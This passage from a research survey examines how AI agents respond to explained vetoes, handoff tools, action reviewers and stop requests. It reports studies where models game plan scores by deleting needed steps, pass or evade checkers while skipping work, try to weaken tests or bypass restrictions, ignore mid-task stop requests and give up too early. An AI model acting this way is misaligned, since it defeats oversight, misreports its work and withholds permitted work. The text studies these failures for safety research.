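Most of the optimizers in the last section learned only that an attempt had scored badly or hadn't passed. An overseer can also give a reason for a veto and let the agent propose nothing when it has no good goal left.

### Refusals that list what is missing

Manchuliantsau (2026), in *Win by Silence*, tested refusals with reasons on a language model that revised 26 business plans to raise their scores. Each plan is a chain of steps. Step $i$ costs $c_i$ and succeeds with probability $p_i$, and the last step leads to an outcome worth $V$. A program computes the score backwards from the end:

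$$R_i = -c_i + p_i R_{i+1}, \qquad R_n = V.$$

This score can reward leaving out necessary work. If a plan drops step $k$ but still claims everything that follows from it, the score changes by

$$\Delta_k = \Big(\prod_{i<k} p_i\Big)\left[c_k + (1-p_k)R_{k+1}\right].$$

Suppose a step costs $1 million and has a 50% chance of leading to something worth $10 million. At that point the plan is worth $4 million with the step and $10 million if the step is deleted. In the 26 plans, 27 of the 57 possible deletions raised the score, and every plan had at least one that did.

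The model revised each plan five times. Its instructions allowed it to add, merge or remove steps, but didn't mention that removing a step could help. In one version of the experiment, the model saw only the score. In the other, a program also checked whether the steps accounted for every change the plan claimed. If they didn't, the program withheld the score and returned a list of unmet requirements.

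| | Score only | Score, refusals and lists |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that improved without a gap | 1 of 26 | 13 of 26 |
| Plans with a high-scoring version that had a gap | 21 of 26 | 17 of 26 |
| Revisions that deleted or merged steps | 74 of 130 | 57 of 130 |

The revision after a refusal closed the gap in 47 of 54 cases, so the model evidently used the lists. But it kept creating gaps. There were only 26 plans, so at least 21 of the 47 repairs must have been to plans the model had already repaired. It seems to have learned to fix a gap when the program pointed it out, but not to avoid creating gaps. And 10 revisions passed the check even though they skipped work.

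The rise from 1 plan to 13 may not be due to the reasons. No version of the experiment refused plans without listing what was missing, and withholding the score is enough to remove the reward for leaving a gap. The sample is also small, with a 95% confidence interval of 32% to 68% for the 13 plans' share of the total. Manchuliantsau is the study's only author and is developing a commercial version of the method. Nobody tried the plans out, so "improved" means only that the score rose and the check found no gap.

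Reasons can also help an agent get past the check. In another test, a model knew how the checker worked and could write the records the checker read. It got plans with missing work past the obligation check in all six cases, each time on the first revision. An overseer who explains every refusal in detail gives a goal generator some of the same knowledge. Manchuliantsau had more success reducing the benefit of evasion. When the program set minimum costs based on the size of the change a plan claimed, and tied some of the records to source material, evasive plans still passed the check but outscored the honest ones in three cases instead of six.

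### A way to hand the task back

Some agents look for workarounds because they have no clear way to give up. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImpasseBench, a benchmark that adds twelve kinds of obstacle to 102 software-repair tasks. The researchers ran eight models with and without a tool for handing the task to a person, for 19,371 runs in total. Six of the obstacles, such as source files the agent has no permission to edit, require outside help. For each run, the researchers identified the step at which the agent had seen enough to know that it needed help.

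Without the tool, agents facing these six obstacles reached that step in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made about 39 more tool calls, and 34.0% used up their 80-step budget. With the tool, they made 17.5 calls after that step, and 6.7% used up the budget. The share that made an unsafe request after seeing enough evidence, such as trying to get around a restriction or weaken a test, fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The researchers found no unsafe requests before that point.

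The agents could already stop honestly without the tool, by ending the run and marking the result as unverified. The tool may have helped mainly by showing that handing back a task was acceptable. It came with instructions about when to use it, so its effect can't be separated from that of the instructions.

The effect varied a lot between models. The share of runs that used up the budget fell by 73 percentage points for Kimi K2.5, while the smaller Qwen3-Coder model handed over only 19.7% of its blocked tasks. On a separate set of tasks, a program that reminded this Qwen model of the failures it had seen raised its handoff rate from 16.3% to 42.5%. The researchers removed the obstacle after each handoff, and the share of blocked tasks the model completed rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The handoff tool also led agents to give up too early in ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra. The fault in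 those runs was temporary and would have cleared after two failed calls.

Most of ImpasseBench's obstacles are faults rather than vetoes. Nobody objects to the task, and a person can usually restore access so the agent can finish. After a goal veto, the agent has to choose a different goal. The main experiment ended each run at the handoff, so it doesn't show what an agent would have tried next.

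Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, separated the option to stop from the instructions about using it. They tested 12 models on 144 risky scenarios with simulated tools, such as a banking app or a smart lock. Telling models that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them that they must quit in certain situations, for example if they couldn't rule out harm, raised it by 0.40. GPT-5 quit 1 scenario in the first case and 17 in the second. Average helpfulness fell by only 0.03, though GPT-4o's fell by about 0.3. The longer instructions were also more forceful, so part of the difference may come from the word "must" rather than the reasons.

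### Explained blocks and plain refusals

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests agents on 45 ordinary computer tasks with an added hazard. In one task, the agent has to delete a user's YouTube history but keep unrelated history in the same browser. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview reviewed each action before it was carried out. When Gemini blocked an action, Claude got a short explanation and had to try something else. The run ended if two further attempts also failed review.

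With the reviewer, safe completions stayed at 62.2%, while unsafe completions fell from 37.8% to 33.3%. The remaining 4.4% of runs ended after repeated blocks. The reviewer turned one unsafe run into a safe one, stopped another unsafe run, and stopped one run that had been safe without it.

These results are weak evidence about the effect of explanations, because Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan didn't test blocks without explanations and the reviewer missed most of the hazards. In a separate test on single actions from similar tasks, no reviewer model had an average F1 score above 0.48 across the three labels it could give. An overseer can explain only the problems it notices, so explanations don't help with forbidden goals that it approves by mistake.

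Agents don't always obey a refusal even when they notice it. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, asked agents to check the free disk space on a server that displayed an unenforced notice telling automated agents to withdraw. Four models withdrew in 66 of 80 trials (82.5%). The rate was 100% for GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but 55% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A fifth model mostly failed to notice the message. When the notice only advised caution or asked agents to slow down, none withdrew in the 176 trials where they saw it, so the agents weren't treating every notice as a ban. In a smaller test, GPT-4o withdrew in all five trials, but in only one of five when it was told in its instructions that the server's owner had authorized the check.

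Requests to stop in the middle of a task worked less well. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini carried on in all 40 trials, including 20 in which they acknowledged the request. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20. In another experiment, six models stopped by themselves in 28 of 120 trials, while a program that ended the run as soon as the request appeared worked in 120 of 120 trials.

A goal veto comes before the agent starts, which is when these models were more likely to obey. But if an overseer approves a vague goal and objects only after seeing the agent's actions, the objection comes mid-task. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because the two kinds of notice also gave different reasons. In the published format, the login notice states that the server is a production system, while the request to stop cites only an operator's request.

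### Reasons as training labels

Reasons can also change how an agent learns from feedback. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, trained a simulated racing car on a person's comparisons of short driving clips. In the usual method, a network learns a reward that predicts which clip the person prefers, with the label $\mu$ set to 1 if it is the first. Kazantzidis and colleagues also asked whether each clip was safe. They kept $\mu = 1$ when only the first clip was safe, and used $\mu = 0.75$ when both were safe and the person preferred the first for another reason.

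If the network predicts with probability $p$ that the first clip is preferred, the strength of the correction is $|p - \mu|$. A network that starts undecided, at $p = 0.5$, gets a correction of 0.5 for a safety reason and 0.25 for any other. The reason is a category that gives some labels more weight, and the agent does not read it as an explanation.

People took 7.88 seconds per comparison when they gave reasons, and 7.09 when they didn't. After 500 comparisons, the car trained with reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences alone (p = 0.0036) or on preferences where the person could also rate two clips as equal (p = 0.0215). It also covered less of the track than the car trained with equal ratings (p = 0.0058).

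The car seems to have learned partly what the person wanted and partly the colors of the road and grass. On a road so narrow that it barely fitted, it still tried to stay off the grass. It coped when the researchers changed the color of either the road or the grass, but failed when they changed both. They think it had learned to associate gray with the road and green with the grass. A goal generator could similarly learn to avoid the word "waste" and still propose packing food in the dishwasher.

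The labels for borderline cases also affected how close the car came to the edge of the road. A second person labeled the same clips and marked most of these cases safe, whereas the first had marked them unsafe or skipped them. Both cars almost never touched the grass, but Kazantzidis and colleagues noticed that the car trained on the second person's labels approached it slightly more often. They didn't measure this difference, and a veto rate wouldn't show it.

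The method depends on accurate safety labels. Performance held up when the researchers corrupted 60% of the comparisons between two safe clips, but collapsed when more than 15% of the comparisons involving an unsafe clip were wrong. An automatic overseer might well make that many mistakes, since OSGuard's best reviewer mislabeled about a fifth of single actions.

### The aim or only the check

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) argues that training with rewards and penalties can only teach an agent to treat breaking a rule as a penalty to weigh against rewards, and that the penalty applies only when someone notices the violation. Its example is an email agent that must keep private messages confidential while negotiating a deal. One version never discloses them, and another discloses them when that would close the deal and nobody would notice. Penalties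 can't favor the first version, because both behave the same way wherever disclosure would be noticed. If disclosing a message is sometimes the only way to close the deal, the second version earns more reward.

Giving a reason doesn't solve this problem for a generator that keeps training on the overseer's decisions, because training also shapes how it responds to reasons. If the generator is told "refused because it wastes food" and earns reward for each accepted goal, it could reduce vetoes by no longer wasting food or by describing the waste less openly. With a frozen generator like LMA3's, the response to a reason depends on what the model learned earlier, and a stated purpose could supply the general rule that Armstrong hoped an AI would infer from its patches.

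The evidence so far suggests that reasons help agents satisfy a check more than they help agents understand its purpose. The repeated gaps in Manchuliantsau's plans support this, as do the ten revisions that passed while skipping work. But the lists in that experiment stated unmet requirements, which are reasons about the check. A reason about the aim would explain why a plan needs the missing work. None of these studies compares the two kinds, although reasons about the aim seem more likely to carry over to goals the check doesn't cover. Telling models that an edit had already been rejected made them much less likely to repeat it, but didn't identify which similar edits to avoid.

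### Proposing nothing

Baum and colleagues use the term "goal pressure" for how strongly training rewards completing a task compared with stopping or handing it back. They argue that lowering this pressure makes violations rarer but does not rule them out. A generator that has to propose a goal every time is under similar pressure.

Suppose an accepted goal earns $v$, a veto costs 1, and proposing nothing earns $b$. If a goal has probability $p$ of acceptance, proposing it is better than proposing nothing when

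$$p > \frac{1+b}{1+v}.$$

The highest reward in Absolute Zero Reasoner is $v = 0.875$. If an empty proposal counts as an error and scores −1, any goal with some chance of passing is worth trying. If an empty proposal scores $b = 0$ instead, a goal needs a 53% chance of passing to be worth trying, and at $b = 0.5$ it needs 80%. At $b = 0.875$ or above, the agent never gains by proposing a goal.

An empty reply from Absolute Zero Reasoner's proposer would fail validation and score −1. But the proposer can avoid this penalty by writing a trivial program that the solver always gets right, which scores 0. An option to propose nothing would keep such programs out of the store and let the overseer see that the proposer had run out of good ideas. A score of 0 might discourage the proposer from using this option, since 0 acts as a penalty when other proposals in the batch score higher. A designer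 could make the option neutral by giving it the batch's average score.

Designers of assistants that act unprompted face a similar choice. *PRISM (2026)* reports that more than half of the proposals from some existing assistants, including one based on GPT-4o, were unnecessary. Its method reduced that share to 22.9%, from 50.2% for an earlier trained assistant, and still identified nearly all the occasions when help was needed. *SHUSH* (Liang, Homsi and Datta, 2026) found that rewarding video assistants for timely answers encourages them to speak too often if the reward ignores how many answers they give. Its alternative penalizes both unnecessary and missed answers.

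Others differ in how they treat silence. The training reward in *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention (2026)* subtracts 0.2 for each wrong accident warning, while a silent assistant only misses the reward for a correct one. If a correct warning earned 1, warning would have a higher expected reward than silence whenever the chance of being right was above one in six. In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents (2026)*, a language model judges silence as if it were a proposal, accepting it if the user needs nothing and rejecting it otherwise.

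That last approach is hard to apply to an autotelic agent, because no user is waiting for help. To penalize an empty proposal fairly, someone would have to know that the agent had missed a good permitted goal. It seems better not to penalize empty proposals, but to reward them less than useful permitted goals so that the agent keeps learning. This would discourage risky proposals when the agent has nothing better to suggest, but it wouldn't stop the agent from concentrating on goals at the edge of what is permitted if those goals reliably pass. In the ten-goal example, goal 7 always passes and is the most interesting permitted goal, so the agent would choose it over proposing nothing.

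Silence also makes drift harder to measure. Suppose 98 (10%) of an agent's 980 accepted goals lie near the edge. If the agent stays silent instead of proposing 490 of the other goals, the near-edge share doubles to 20%, even though the number of near-edge goals hasn't changed. An experimenter should therefore also count near-edge goals per round, including silent rounds.
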